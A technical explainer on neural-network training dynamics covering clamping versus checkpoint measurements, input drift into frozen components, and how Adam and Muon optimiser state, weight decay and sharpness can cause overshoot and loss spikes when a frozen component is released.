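Singh and colleagues (2025) extended the model to two competing strategies that share b and c, each with its own third vector. The strategy that learned faster appeared first, then gave way to the one with the lower final loss. The model also implied that the faster strategy would last if it could perform as well as the other. Singh and colleagues tested this in a transformer by making the relevant example image identical to the query, which made in-context learning easier, and in-context learning persisted. This result makes the product model more convincing, though it doesn't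 show that a transformer has exactly three such factors.

### Clamps and checkpoint measurements

An alternative that takes less compute than clamping is to train the network normally, save checkpoints, and supply the other parts only when testing each checkpoint. This measures how far a component has developed in the baseline run, while clamping measures how fast it could develop if the other parts were ready.

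The two methods give very different results in the three-factor example. At step 50 of the run in which everything trains, *a* is only about 0.2. Setting b and c to 1 at that checkpoint gives a loss of 0.32, not far below the 0.405 from the same test at step 0. In a run with b and c clamped at 1, *a* is above 0.99 by step 50. The checkpoint test therefore shows a plateau and then a drop even for a factor that would learn exponentially on its own, because the other factors slowed its learning during training.

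Singh and colleagues found the same contrast in their transformer. Measurements at checkpoints correctly showed copying ahead of the rest of the circuit, but they made every part seem to appear suddenly. Only the clamped runs showed that copying could be learned smoothly. The checkpoint measurements are still needed to establish what happened in ordinary training. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped step takes about three times as much compute as a checkpoint measurement, though clamped runs may need far fewer steps.

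Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used both approaches. For a given prompt, they found the first saved Pythia checkpoint that could answer it and copied the attention patterns of 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance without training, so the rest of the earlier network could already use those patterns. They chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery may be weaker on new prompts.

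Baherwani and colleagues then intervened during training on a task where they knew the ideal attention pattern. A one-layer transformer had to compute 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. In ordinary training, it learned the outputs one at a time in sudden jumps. When they increased the attention scores for the relevant inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. This supports the view that learning where to attend caused most of the delay. Increasing the scores constrains the network less than a clamp would, because the network can still change its attention.

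### What an idealised clamp can give away

A perfect attention pattern may never occur in the baseline run. Trained heads usually divide their attention, and later layers learn to work with the imperfect result. An experiment with a perfect pattern shows what the rest of the network could learn under ideal conditions, but it can overstate how much the rest of the network is helped by the component that normally develops.

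Singh and colleagues acknowledge this for their full first-layer clamp, which they describe as "making the task a bit easier for the network". Normally, a token's vector contains information about both the current and the previous token, and the second layer has to separate them. The clamp supplies the two kinds of information in separate forward passes. A plateau that remains on this easier task is good evidence for their conclusion that the second layer contains interacting parts. However, the easier task makes the experiment less reliable for estimating how much time an ordinary, fully trained first layer would save.

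The copying clamp also limits the answer to the two labels in the sequence from the start, ruling out the other three. An unclamped network has to learn this restriction, which brings it to the 50% plateau. Part of the time the clamp saves may come from skipping this stage rather than from the copying mechanism. A fairer comparison would restrict the baseline network's output to the same two labels.

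Fixing the weights is suitable for testing a particular trained component, including the directions it uses, while clamping the activations is better for testing the function the component performs. If trained weights from the same seed and an ideal clamp both speed up learning, the function is probably responsible. If only the clamp speeds it up, the weights may be imperfect, or their output may be hard for the new network to use.

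### Frozen weights with changing inputs

The donor layers avoided input drift because everything before the second layer was frozen. A component in the middle of a network usually lacks this protection. *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) studies how changes elsewhere in a trained network reach frozen neurons when the network learns a new task. In its proposed method, Guarded Freezing, the choice of what to freeze depends on whether those changes can be blocked.

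The clearest test used VGG-8, a small image classifier without residual connections. The network learned to classify everyday objects, then to recognise house numbers. Aguilar froze 40% or 70% of its neurons and either kept or cut the connections from trainable neurons into the frozen group. Connections from frozen to trainable neurons remained, so the trainable neurons could still use the frozen neurons' output for the new task.

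Aguilar selected the frozen group at random, by an existing rule called DEFT, or by a score called removal-value. Removal-value ranks the neurons within a layer by the size of their outgoing weights multiplied by their typical activation. The table gives accuracy on the original task, averaged over 20 transfers. Chance accuracy was about 5% because each transfer used 20 of the original classes.

| Frozen group | 40% frozen, connections kept | 40% frozen, connections cut | 70% frozen, connections kept | 70% frozen, connections cut |
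|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.36% | 5.03% | 6.99% | 8.69% |
| DEFT | 6.21% | 13.88% | 5.08% | 52.11% |
| Removal-value | 6.67% | 18.54% | 5.58% | 57.33% |

When the connections were kept, freezing 70% of the neurons preserved almost none of the original ability, however carefully the neurons were chosen. The frozen weights were intact, but their inputs had changed. Cutting the connections raised accuracy on the original task to 57.33% for the best group. Accuracy on the new task was between 80% and 82% in all these runs, so the protected networks still learned it.

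The random groups show that cutting connections is not enough by itself. The cut stops later drift, but it also immediately changes the frozen neurons' inputs by removing signals they used to receive. A group keeps working only if it contains enough of the original computation to do without the rest. An experiment that isolates a component this way needs to test it after the cut but before any training, to separate the two effects. The learning rate also matters, since training every weight at one-twentieth of the rate used for the frozen groups preserved 32.56%, more than any group with 40% frozen.

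### Why a transformer is hard to isolate

In a transformer, a frozen neuron in layer ℓ reads a sum of everything that earlier parts have added to the residual stream:

h = e + (outputs of all earlier attention and feed-forward layers) + (output of attention in layer ℓ)

Here e is the token's embedding. If any term changes, so does the neuron's input. Cutting the connections between neurons in the feed-forward layers doesn't prevent this, because other parts of the network can still change the neuron's input through h. Protecting the neuron completely would require freezing everything that contributes to h, or giving the neuron a separate stream that trainable parts cannot write to.

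Aguilar measured the sources of the drift in nine fine-tuning runs. Attention accounted for 49% of it, trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%, and other frozen neurons for 24%. The frozen neurons contributed because their inputs changed, which changed the outputs they passed to later layers.

The consequences were large in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model that Aguilar taught 150 invented facts. Retention was the lowest of its scores on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 0.25:

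| What Aguilar froze | Retention |
|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.577 |
| Nothing | 0.263 |
| Attention | 0.356 |
| Attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 |
| Attention and the 35.2% with the highest drift-value | 0.502 |

All four fine-tuned versions recalled about 99% of the new facts. Drift-value estimates how much an update to a weight would disturb later computation. For the weight that connects input j to output i, it is

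rᵢ² · E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the average squared input and rᵢ measures how strongly a change in output i affects what follows. The current size of the weight is not part of the formula, because even a tiny weight can cause a large disturbance if it changes while its input is strong. Freezing the weights with high scores reduces drift at its source, but doesn't eliminate it. An older score based on squared gradients worked about equally well, so the results support protecting sensitive weights more than they support this particular formula.

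Cutting local connections did little to preserve the accuracy of DINOv3, an image transformer. Aguilar froze about 40% of its feed-forward neurons, selected by DEFT, and trained the model to recognise objects from 3D points. Its accuracy on the original images fell from 0.728 to 0.030 when the connections into the frozen neurons were kept, and to 0.044 when the feed-forward connections were cut. The residual paths remained open in both versions.

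These experiments measure only whether a trained network keeps an old ability. Input drift is probably at least as important when a network is trained from scratch, because its earlier layers change much more. Drift is a problem only when researchers interpret fixed weights as a fixed function. When Singh and colleagues froze a trained second layer and trained the first, they wanted to study the changing inputs.

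### Normalisation can change a frozen component

Even if the optimiser leaves every frozen weight alone, a normalisation layer can change the component's output. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, transforms each activation x as

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both. These update during the forward pass, so they keep changing even if the optimiser skips γ and β. If each batch replaces a tenth of the running average, a common setting, 12% of the old average remains after 20 batches. Freezing the layer fully also requires switching it to evaluation mode, so that it uses its stored averages and stops updating them.

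Changing the trainable parameters γ and β can also greatly reduce accuracy on the old task, even if the main weights stay fixed. In Aguilar's version of an earlier VGG-8 experiment, accuracy on the old task was 6.1% after tuning only the batch-normalisation layers for the new task, compared with 62.8% after tuning only the output layer. Aguilar restored the original output layer and running averages before testing, so the low accuracy after tuning batch normalisation presumably came from the changes to γ and β. Aguilar's guarantee for isolated neurons therefore holds only if normalisation stays unchanged.

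LayerNorm and RMSNorm don't keep running averages, but they do rescale the residual stream, so a frozen component contributes less as the rest of the stream grows. A large frozen output also shrinks the contribution of everything else in the stream. If a frozen head adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the rest of the stream, its share of the total length falls from 0.45 to 0.10 as the rest grows from length 2 to length 10. In Aguilar's measurements, this effect accounted for less than 1% of the total drift, but those measurements came from fine-tuning, and the stream's length can change much more when a network trains from scratch.

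To find out which of these changes occurred, researchers can save the component's inputs for a fixed set of examples when the freeze begins. At the end, they can run the component on both the saved inputs and the inputs the current network produces for the same examples. If the output for the saved inputs has changed, the component or its normalisation was not fully frozen. If only the output for the current inputs has changed, the cause is input drift.

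## What happens to the optimiser's memory when a component is frozen and released?

A component's weights can stay fixed for a whole freeze while the optimiser's record of them changes. For each weight, Adam uses a first moment, a second moment and a step count, which together determine how far the weight moves when it trains again. During a freeze, the optimiser can leave this state untouched or let both moments decay, and the researcher can also reset everything at release. The first update after release can differ threefold between these treatments, and later ones by more than six times, even if the weights, data and gradients are the same. Without knowing the treatment, readers can't tell whether rapid movement after release is catch-up or a side effect of the optimiser. (Plain gradient descent has no memory, so it doesn't have this problem.)

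### A missing gradient and a zero gradient

In PyTorch, a frozen weight can have a gradient of zero or no gradient at all. According to the documentation page *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimisers skip a weight that has no gradient but carry out an ordinary update when the gradient is zero. Skipping leaves the weight, both moments and the step count unchanged, with no weight decay. An update with a zero gradient advances the step count, shrinks both moments and can still move the weight.

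A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* shows that Adam treats a gradient of zero differently from a missing gradient. The example uses a single weight and a learning rate of 1. The weight had been marked as non-trainable, but Adam still had moments from earlier updates. When the gradient was zero, Adam moved the weight from −2.6148 to −3.1908. When the gradient was missing, the weight stayed at −3.1908.

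Marking a weight as non-trainable is not always enough to freeze it, because the optimiser checks only whether the weight has a gradient. By default, PyTorch removes old gradients before each step, so the optimiser skips the frozen weight. If the training code sets them to zero instead, the optimiser keeps updating the weight. Switching off a head by multiplying its output by zero also produces zero gradients, because the head is still part of the computation.

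Freezing one attention head is particularly awkward because many transformers store the weights of all the heads in a layer as one matrix, and PyTorch can skip only the whole matrix. Setting the gradient to zero for one head's weights doesn't freeze them. A user in another forum thread, *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, tried this on part of an image filter with momentum and weight decay, and the weights still changed. A safer method is to save the head's weights and moments when the freeze begins and restore them after every update.

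### When the optimiser skips the component

Skipping preserves the moments from step s, but the component's gradients may be very different by the time it is released. In the two-weight model, suppose we freeze *a* at step 10, when its value is 0.26 and its gradient has magnitude 0.24. Once *b* has grown enough for the product to reach 0.5, the gradient of *a* has magnitude 0.96, four times as large. If the freeze lasts until the network has solved the task, the gradient is close to zero.

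To see what stale moments do, let r be the root-mean-square gradient before the freeze, so the old second moment is r². Suppose the old first moment is close to zero, the gradient after release is constant at k·r, and ε is negligible. If training had already run for several thousand steps, bias correction has almost no effect. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the size of update n after release, in multiples of the learning rate, is

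k(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(0.999ⁿ + k²(1 − 0.999ⁿ))

For k = 10, the first step is 0.95 learning rates. The steps then grow to a peak of 5.1 learning rates after about 20 updates and are still 3.1 at update 100. They grow because the first moment, in the numerator, averages over roughly the last 10 gradients, while the second moment, in the denominator, averages over roughly the last 1,000, so the numerator reflects the larger gradient much sooner. Over the first 100 updates, the weight moves about four times as far as it would with steps of one learning rate.

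In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) derived a similar formula for reinforcement learning, where gradients can change abruptly during training. They assumed that the old gradient was constant too, which adds a contribution from the old first moment but barely changes the peak.

The overshoot depends heavily on β₂. With β₂ = 0.95, the second moment adapts within a few dozen updates, and the peak falls from 5.1 to 1.1. A researcher using PyTorch's default of 0.999 could therefore see rapid movement after release that would not appear in the same network with β₂ = 0.95.

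Stale moments can also slow learning. If the new gradient is a tenth of the old one, each step is only about 0.1 times the learning rate for the first few hundred updates, and steps take about 3,500 updates to reach half the learning rate. The steps are small because the optimiser is dividing by an outdated second moment, but the component could look as if it had lost its ability to learn.

The old first moment matters mainly when it was large and pointed in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient was constant before the freeze and reverses sign afterwards without changing size. Momentum then moves the weight the wrong way for six updates, by a total of 2.4 learning rates. This error fades much sooner than one caused by the old second moment.

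### When the component receives zero gradients

With zero gradients, the component drifts at the start of the freeze because of leftover momentum. If m and q are its moments at that point, the drift adds up to

η·(m/√q)·Σⱼ (0.9/√0.999)ʲ ≈ 9.0·η·m/√q

where j counts updates from 1. A weight with a steady gradient has a ratio m/√q of about 1, so it moves about 9 learning rates after the supposed freeze. Most of this drift takes place in the first 20 or so updates.

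Weight decay continues throughout the freeze. With AdamW, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a weight loses 0.01% of its value per step, or 63% over 10,000 steps. The weight can shrink much faster with the older form of weight decay, which passes through the moments and is still the default in PyTorch's *Adam*. When the loss contributes nothing, λθ is the only gradient left, and Adam enlarges it by dividing by √q. If q comes from gradients of about 0.001, then a λ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 shrink the weight by about 1% per step once the first moment has adjusted, compared with 0.001% for AdamW with the same settings.

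The second moment has a half-life of about 690 steps under zero gradients, so it can become far too small during a long freeze. Once both moments are practically zero, update n after release has a size of

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / √(1 − 0.999ⁿ)

The first step after release is 0.1/√0.001, or 3.16 learning rates, and the steps peak at 6.6 learning rates at update 12. The size of the new gradient cancels out, so the overshoot happens even if the gradient is no larger than before the freeze. Bias correction prevents this at the start of training, when the moments are also near zero, but here the step count has kept rising, so the correction has almost vanished.

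Shorter freezes have smaller effects. If the gradient returns to its old size after 1,000 steps of zero gradients, the update peaks at about 1.6 learning rates. After 4,600 steps, it peaks at 5.1. By then √q has fallen to a tenth of its old value, which has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the gradient.

### When the researcher resets the state

A full reset sets both moments and the step count to zero at release. Bias correction then works as intended. For a constant gradient g, it gives m̂ = g and q̂ = g² at every update, so the size of every step equals the learning rate.

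The two moments and the step count all have to be reset. Clearing the moments but keeping a large step count produces the same overshoot of 6.6 learning rates as a long run of zero gradients. This is easy to do by accident when resetting a single head, because PyTorch keeps one step count for the whole matrix. A researcher can avoid it by storing the head's weights separately.

A component can start with fresh optimiser state at release even if the researcher did not choose to reset it. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adam* shows that Adam creates a weight's state only when the weight first receives a gradient. A component that the optimiser has skipped since step 0 therefore starts with fresh moments at release, while a component frozen at step 500 resumes with its state from that step. In a scan over s, the optimiser therefore treats the point at s = 0 differently from all the others,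 which could create an apparent difference between never having trained and having trained briefly.

Building a new optimiser at release erases the stored moments for the whole network, including parts that were never frozen. The documentation for Adam describes a more limited method, which is to add newly unfrozen layers to the existing optimiser as a separate group. When reloading a saved optimiser, PyTorch matches saved states to weights by their order without checking the match, so a component could receive another component's moments if the list of trainable weights has changed.

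A reset also has drawbacks, because the optimiser loses its estimates of how large each weight's gradients usually are and must rebuild them from a few batches. On the first update, m̂/√q̂ is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, however small that gradient is. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, its first step after a reset is therefore a full learning rate in a random direction. In ordinary training, its steps have a typical size of √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23 learning rates, because the noise partly cancels in the first moment.

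Ellis and colleagues propose resetting only the step count, a method they call Adam-Rel. It keeps both moments and makes the first steps smaller. The table gives the step size after release as a multiple of the learning rate. The values are calculated with a gradient ten times the old root-mean-square value and, where the state is kept, an old first moment near zero. β₂ is 0.999 unless stated otherwise.

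| Optimiser treatment | Update 1 | Update 12 | Update 20 | Update 100 | Update 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, state kept | 0.95 | 4.86 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.25 |
| Skipped, state kept, β₂ = 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zero gradients until both moments vanish | 3.16 | 6.57 | 6.24 | 3.24 | 1.26 |
| Moments and step count reset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the step count reset | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

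A constant gradient is an idealisation. Real gradients are noisy, so the first moment is usually smaller than the root-mean-square gradient, which makes the steps smaller. The gradient can also shrink or change sign as soon as the component moves. The table is best read as showing how large an error the optimiser could introduce.

### How a decaying second moment causes loss spikes

Whether a large step raises the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of movement. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*. They began with the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent is stable on it for any learning rate below 2, but Adam produced loss spikes at far lower learning rates.

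For one weight with curvature h, Adam becomes unstable when

(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) · h/√q̂ > 2/η

With β₁ = 0.9, the condition becomes η·h/√q̂ > 38. The left side is the effective curvature, after momentum and division by √q̂ have changed the size of the updates. As the loss falls, so do the gradient and the second moment q̂, and the left side rises until the weight crosses the limit, even though the true curvature h hasn't changed.

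Crossing the limit briefly causes only small oscillations. A spike occurs only if the second moment keeps falling after the gradient has started to rise. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the effective curvature crossed the limit at step 782. The new squared gradients were still too small to affect the average, so the second moment kept shrinking by almost 1% per step until step 845, when the gradient became large enough to stop it. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the second moment responded almost immediately, and the loss oscillated without a spike.

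Bai and colleagues divide this process into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients in some layers shrink, their second moments decay, and the effective curvature rises.
3. The effective curvature exceeds 2/η and stays there. The loss rises once the effective curvature along the gradient also exceeds this limit.
4. The growing gradients finally raise the second moment.
5. The effective curvature drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

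The condition on the gradient's direction in stage 3 matters in networks with many weights, where one direction can be unstable while the loss still falls along the others. In a small network trained with Adam, the largest effective curvature exceeded the limit at 10 steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the effective curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit.

They found the same pattern in larger models. In an eight-layer transformer with about 10 million weights, the second moments of the embeddings and value matrices shrank to 0.999003 of their value at each step before each of seven spikes, which is almost exactly β₂. A language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, had fewer spikes when they lowered β₂. Their rigorous analysis covers only a quadratic loss with a single weight, and they acknowledge that true curvature and the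 decaying second moment probably act together in large models.

Nothing was frozen in these runs, but zero gradients during a freeze cause the same decay, and the frozen weight cannot move to stop it. Suppose η·h/√q̂ is 1 when a component freezes. If its curvature stays the same, about 7,300 steps of zero gradients raise this ratio to 38. The component is then unstable from its first updates after release, and it could begin at stage 3.

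A spike can also start in parts that were never frozen. If freezing one component leaves the network on a long plateau, the gradients of the other parts may shrink, and their second moments will then shrink too. Releasing the component may then suddenly increase those gradients. Resetting the optimiser's memory for only the released component would not prevent such a spike.

### Detecting an outdated second moment

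Before Bai and colleagues explained the mechanism in detail, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, had linked loss spikes to outdated second moments. They trained networks of up to about a billion weights to match images with captions. For each layer, they computed

RMSₜ = √(average of gₜ²/qₜ over the layer's weights)

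RMSₜ is close to 1 when the second moment matches the current gradients, and much larger when the second moment is too small. In the layer that first converts image patches into vectors, RMSₜ usually jumped shortly before a loss spike. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came 1 to 8 iterations after a jump, while the probability of a loss spike following a jump this closely by chance was 1%. The other layers examined did not show this relationship.

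Recording RMSₜ for every layer before and after a release is an easy way to check whether outdated moments are involved. If the optimiser skipped a component while it was frozen, and the component's gradient is now ten times its old value, RMSₜ is about 9.5 on the first update. If the optimiser instead received a long run of zero gradients for the component, RMSₜ is about 32 on that update.

Wortsman and colleagues also used RMSₜ to prevent spikes. Their optimiser, StableAdamW, uses update clipping, which divides a layer's learning rate by RMSₜ whenever RMSₜ exceeds 1. If every weight in the layer has the same constant gradient and second moment, update clipping cancels the error exactly. The step is then (1 − 0.9ⁿ) times the original learning rate, regardless of what happened to the second moment during the freeze. Lowering β₂ also prevented spikes, but lowering it too far slowed training.

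### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The training objective of a reinforcement learning agent often changes abruptly, which makes these agents a useful test of optimiser resets. Rainbow, an agent that plays Atari video games, learns from targets computed by an older copy of itself. This copy normally stays fixed for 8,000 updates, then a newer one replaces it. Each replacement changes the loss, although no weights in the learning network are frozen.

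Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, reset Adam at every replacement. The average cosine similarity between the first moment and the current gradient over 12 games was 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after it, so the old momentum contained no useful information about the new direction. Resetting improved Rainbow's scores on these games and on the full set of 55.

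Asadi and colleagues also found that resetting only the first moment did not help, resetting only the second helped considerably, and resetting both worked best. This fits the arithmetic above, since Adam replaces an outdated first moment within a few dozen updates but can take thousands to replace an outdated second moment.

Ellis and colleagues, unlike Asadi and colleagues, found that full resets reduced performance. They tested DQN, a simpler relative of Rainbow, on ten Atari games. As a percentage of human performance, DQN scored 28.8% with ordinary Adam, 23.5% with a full reset, and 65.7% with a reset of only the step count. A full reset also did much worse than ordinary Adam with PPO, another learning method, in a survival game. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the choice of games and their separate tuning of each optimiser may explain the disagreement.

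Preventing large steps may not be the main advantage of resetting only the step count. In their PPO runs with ordinary Adam, Ellis and colleagues found that gradients increased by only about 29% after each change of objective. By the formula above, such an increase can't raise the steps beyond 1.3 learning rates. They propose that the smaller steps after each reset also help, much as a temporary reduction in the learning rate would.

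A full reset is probably less harmful in a freezing experiment than in PPO. PPO collects new data after every few updates, so resetting each time never lets the moments settle, whereas a component is usually released only once. These studies also measure final performance, but someone studying catch-up needs to know how large the first few hundred steps were. For that purpose, the predictable steps after a reset may matter more than the lost information.

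### What a new warmup does

Researchers commonly warm up the learning rate at the start of training, raising it gradually from zero. Repeating the warmup at release keeps the steps small while the optimiser gathers new moments. It can also prevent the overshoot from outdated moments, provided it lasts long enough. For a skipped component whose gradient has risen tenfold, a linear warmup over 100 updates reduces the step at update 20 from 5.1 to 1.0 times the full learning rate. But the steps still reach 3.1 times that rate when the warmup ends, because the second moment has not caught up. A warmup of 1,000 updates, roughly the length of the second moment's memory, limits the peak to 1.25. After a long run of zero gradients, the corresponding peaks are 3.2 and 1.26.

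A long warmup slows learning, which could hide rapid catch-up. For example, a linear warmup over 1,000 updates provides the same total learning rate as 500 updates at the full rate. Warming up the entire network would also slow the parts that were never frozen, so it's better to give the released component its own learning-rate schedule. It's also better to apply that schedule and any reset to the same component in the baseline run, at the same step.

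The closest large-scale parallel is continued pretraining, in which researchers resume training a finished model on new data. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) trained on 100 billion tokens from each dataset and reset the optimiser between datasets, as is common when starting from published weights. In the language-model experiments of *FIRE* (2026), the learning rate restarts from zero in the second phase and rises over the first 10% of that phase's updates.

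*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula for the loss to predict that a higher peak learning rate speeds up learning on the new data but raises the loss on the old data. If an experiment releases a component late in training, when the learning rate is almost zero, a new warmup could therefore also change much of the rest of the network.

One way to avoid this is to release the component while the learning rate is constant. *CoPeP* (2026), a benchmark for models of protein sequences, uses this approach for continued pretraining. The learning rate falls to zero at the end of each training phase, but the next phase starts from the checkpoint saved before the fall began. The first phase did no worse with this schedule than with the usual cosine schedule, reaching a validation perplexity of 5.43 compared with 5.44.

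Researchers could also keep both moments current during the freeze by computing the component's real gradients and updating the moments at every step, while leaving the weights unchanged. The second moment would then match recent gradients at release, without a reset. This requires extra computation, and the first moment may be large if the gradients have pointed the same way for a long time. In that case, the first steps could be about as large as the learning rate, but not five or six times as large unless the release itself changed the gradients.

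### Muon has no second moment

Muon, a newer optimiser for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, avoids the overshoot caused by an outdated second moment because it doesn't keep one. As PyTorch's *Muon* documentation describes, it stores a single momentum matrix B:

Bₜ = 0.95·Bₜ₋₁ + gₜ

Muon then makes the update approximately orthogonal, so it has about the same strength in every direction it affects. Multiplying B by 10 leaves the update almost unchanged. So if Muon skips a component during a freeze, a tenfold increase in the component's gradient at release can't make its steps five times larger.

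The old momentum can still point the wrong way after release. Suppose the gradient was constant before the freeze and is constant in another direction after release. With PyTorch's default settings, the new gradients outweigh the old momentum after about 13 updates if both have the same size. If the new gradients are ten times smaller, this takes about 46 updates. Until then, the component moves at full speed, partly in an outdated direction.

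Zero gradients are a much more serious problem with Muon than with Adam. The momentum buffer B shrinks by 5% per step but keeps its direction, and Muon rescales every update to full size until B is so small that ε (10⁻⁷ by default) becomes significant. If B starts with a norm of 1, that takes at least 310 steps. A matrix that the researcher believes is frozen could therefore receive more than 300 full-size updates in the direction of its last momentum. In the steady-gradient example, leftover momentum in Adam moves a weight by at most about 9 times the learning rate. PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.1 for Muon would also shrink the matrix throughout the freeze.

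Resetting Muon means setting its momentum buffer B to zero. The first update after release is then full-size but depends on the gradient from only one batch. Muon also orthogonalises the update, which strengthens directions in which that gradient was weak and may have been mostly noise. A short learning-rate warmup keeps the updates smaller until B has averaged several batches. Muon has no second moment to rebuild, so the warmup doesn't need to last 1,000 updates.

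Most networks trained with Muon still use Adam for some of their weights. PyTorch's Muon handles only matrices, and its documentation recommends AdamW for biases and embeddings. When a whole layer is released, its matrices may therefore take steps of normal size while its biases overshoot, so both optimisers need an appropriate reset or warmup.

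## Can release raise the loss even with a fresh optimiser?

Release can raise the loss even under plain gradient descent, which keeps no record of past gradients, because the loss may curve steeply in the directions the released component adds. The sharpness, S, is the largest curvature in any trainable direction. Along that direction, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by roughly 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

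While a component is frozen, its directions don't count towards the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss), because the optimiser can't move along them. *Weight-norm Criticality* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) uses the standard linear algebra result that the largest curvature over all the weights is at least as large as the largest over any subset of them. Sharpness therefore can't fall at the moment of release, but it may rise.

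### Releasing the small weight

In the two-weight model with *a* held at 0.1, *b* grows towards 10. During the freeze, only the curvature along *b* matters. It is a² = 0.01, so training would be stable at any learning rate below 200. Once *a* is free and the product *ab* is close to 1, the sharpness is almost exactly a² + b², or about 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, this is above the stability limit of 20, whereas the baseline solution, a = b = 1, has a sharpness of only 2.

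Suppose we release *a* after about 4,600 steps, when b = 9.9. The product is 0.99 and the sharpness 98, so the first steps multiply the error by about −8.8:

| Step after release | a | b | Error, 1 − ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 9.900 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.110 | 9.900 | −0.088 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 9.899 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 9.901 | −6.82 |
| 4 | −5.96 | 9.36 | 56.8 |

The loss goes from 0.00005 to about 1,600 in four steps, and the run then diverges. At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability limit is 200, and the first step cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 without a spike. With separate learning rates, stability requires η_a·b² + η_b·a² to stay below 2, so the rate for *b* can stay at 0.1 if the rate for *a* is below 0.02.

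Release can still raise the loss with a fresh Adam optimiser. At a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's full-size first step takes *a* to 0.2 and *b* to 10, so their product jumps from 0.99 to 2. At Adam's default rate of 0.001, the first step brings the product almost exactly to 1.

The length of the freeze matters because *b* keeps growing until the task is solved. These are the outcomes under plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1:

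| Frozen steps | b at release | Sharpness | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0 | 16 | The error shrinks from the first step |
| 800 | 5.6 | 31 | The loss rises from 0.1 to about 50, then falls to zero |
| 4,600 | 9.9 | 98 | The run diverges |

The boundaries are at about 580 and 990 steps. A researcher who tried only short freezes would conclude that release is harmless, even though *a* is the same in every row.

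### Weight decay can sharpen a frozen layer

Freezing can also raise the curvature of the loss with respect to the frozen weights if weight decay keeps shrinking them. Many layers feed straight into a normalisation step, which cancels the scale of their weights. Halving such a layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged, but a step of a given size changes the direction of the weights twice as much. Li and colleagues show that multiplying these weights by α multiplies their curvature by 1/α². In the previous section's AdamW example, a supposedly frozen weight loses 63% of its value over 10,000 steps. The same shrinkage across one of these layers would raise its curvature more than sevenfold.

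They froze nothing in their experiments, but the spikes they predict did appear. Stronger weight decay made loss spikes more frequent in a transformer with 187 million weights and in small digit classifiers with normalisation, but not in the same classifiers without it. This source of curvature disappears if the optimiser skips the frozen weights.

### Spikes that settle

Between the stable and divergent cases, the loss rises and then falls again. When we release *a* at b = 9.9 with a learning rate of η = 0.03, the sharpness is 98, which lies between 2/η = 67 and 4/η = 133. The error changes sign and nearly doubles in size at each step, reaching −27 at step 13, when the loss is about 370. The error then shrinks to zero, and the run ends near a = 0.30 and b = 3.3, where the sharpness is only 11.

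Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. They derived it for a linear network with one hidden layer, beginning with a target of 0. With one weight per layer, output f and S = a² + b², their exact update equations are

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ·(1 − ηSₜ + η²fₜ²)

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + η·fₜ²·(ηSₜ − 4)

If ηS is between 2 and 4, the output grows at first, but by the second equation S falls at every step, until it is low enough for the output to shrink again. If ηS is above 4, S and the output grow together.

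Our target is 1, which changes the second equation. With e = 1 − ab, it becomes

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ·(1 + η²e²) + 4η·e·ab

The last term is positive whenever the product is between 0 and 1, so S can rise a little on some steps. In the run above, S barely moves for ten steps. It falls substantially only when the error is so large that it hardly matters whether the target is 1 or 0.

The upper limit survives this change almost intact. For two factors with target y, Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove that gradient descent converges from almost every starting point if the learning rate is below

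η\* = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (S + √(S² − 16y(ab − y))) }

and fails above it. At a = 0.1 and b = 9.9 this gives 0.041, practically the same as 4/S. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, had already proved convergence up to a slightly lower limit, 0.039 here, and showed that the solution then satisfies a² + b² ≤ 2/η. A large learning rate can thus force a lopsided pair of weights towards a more even split.

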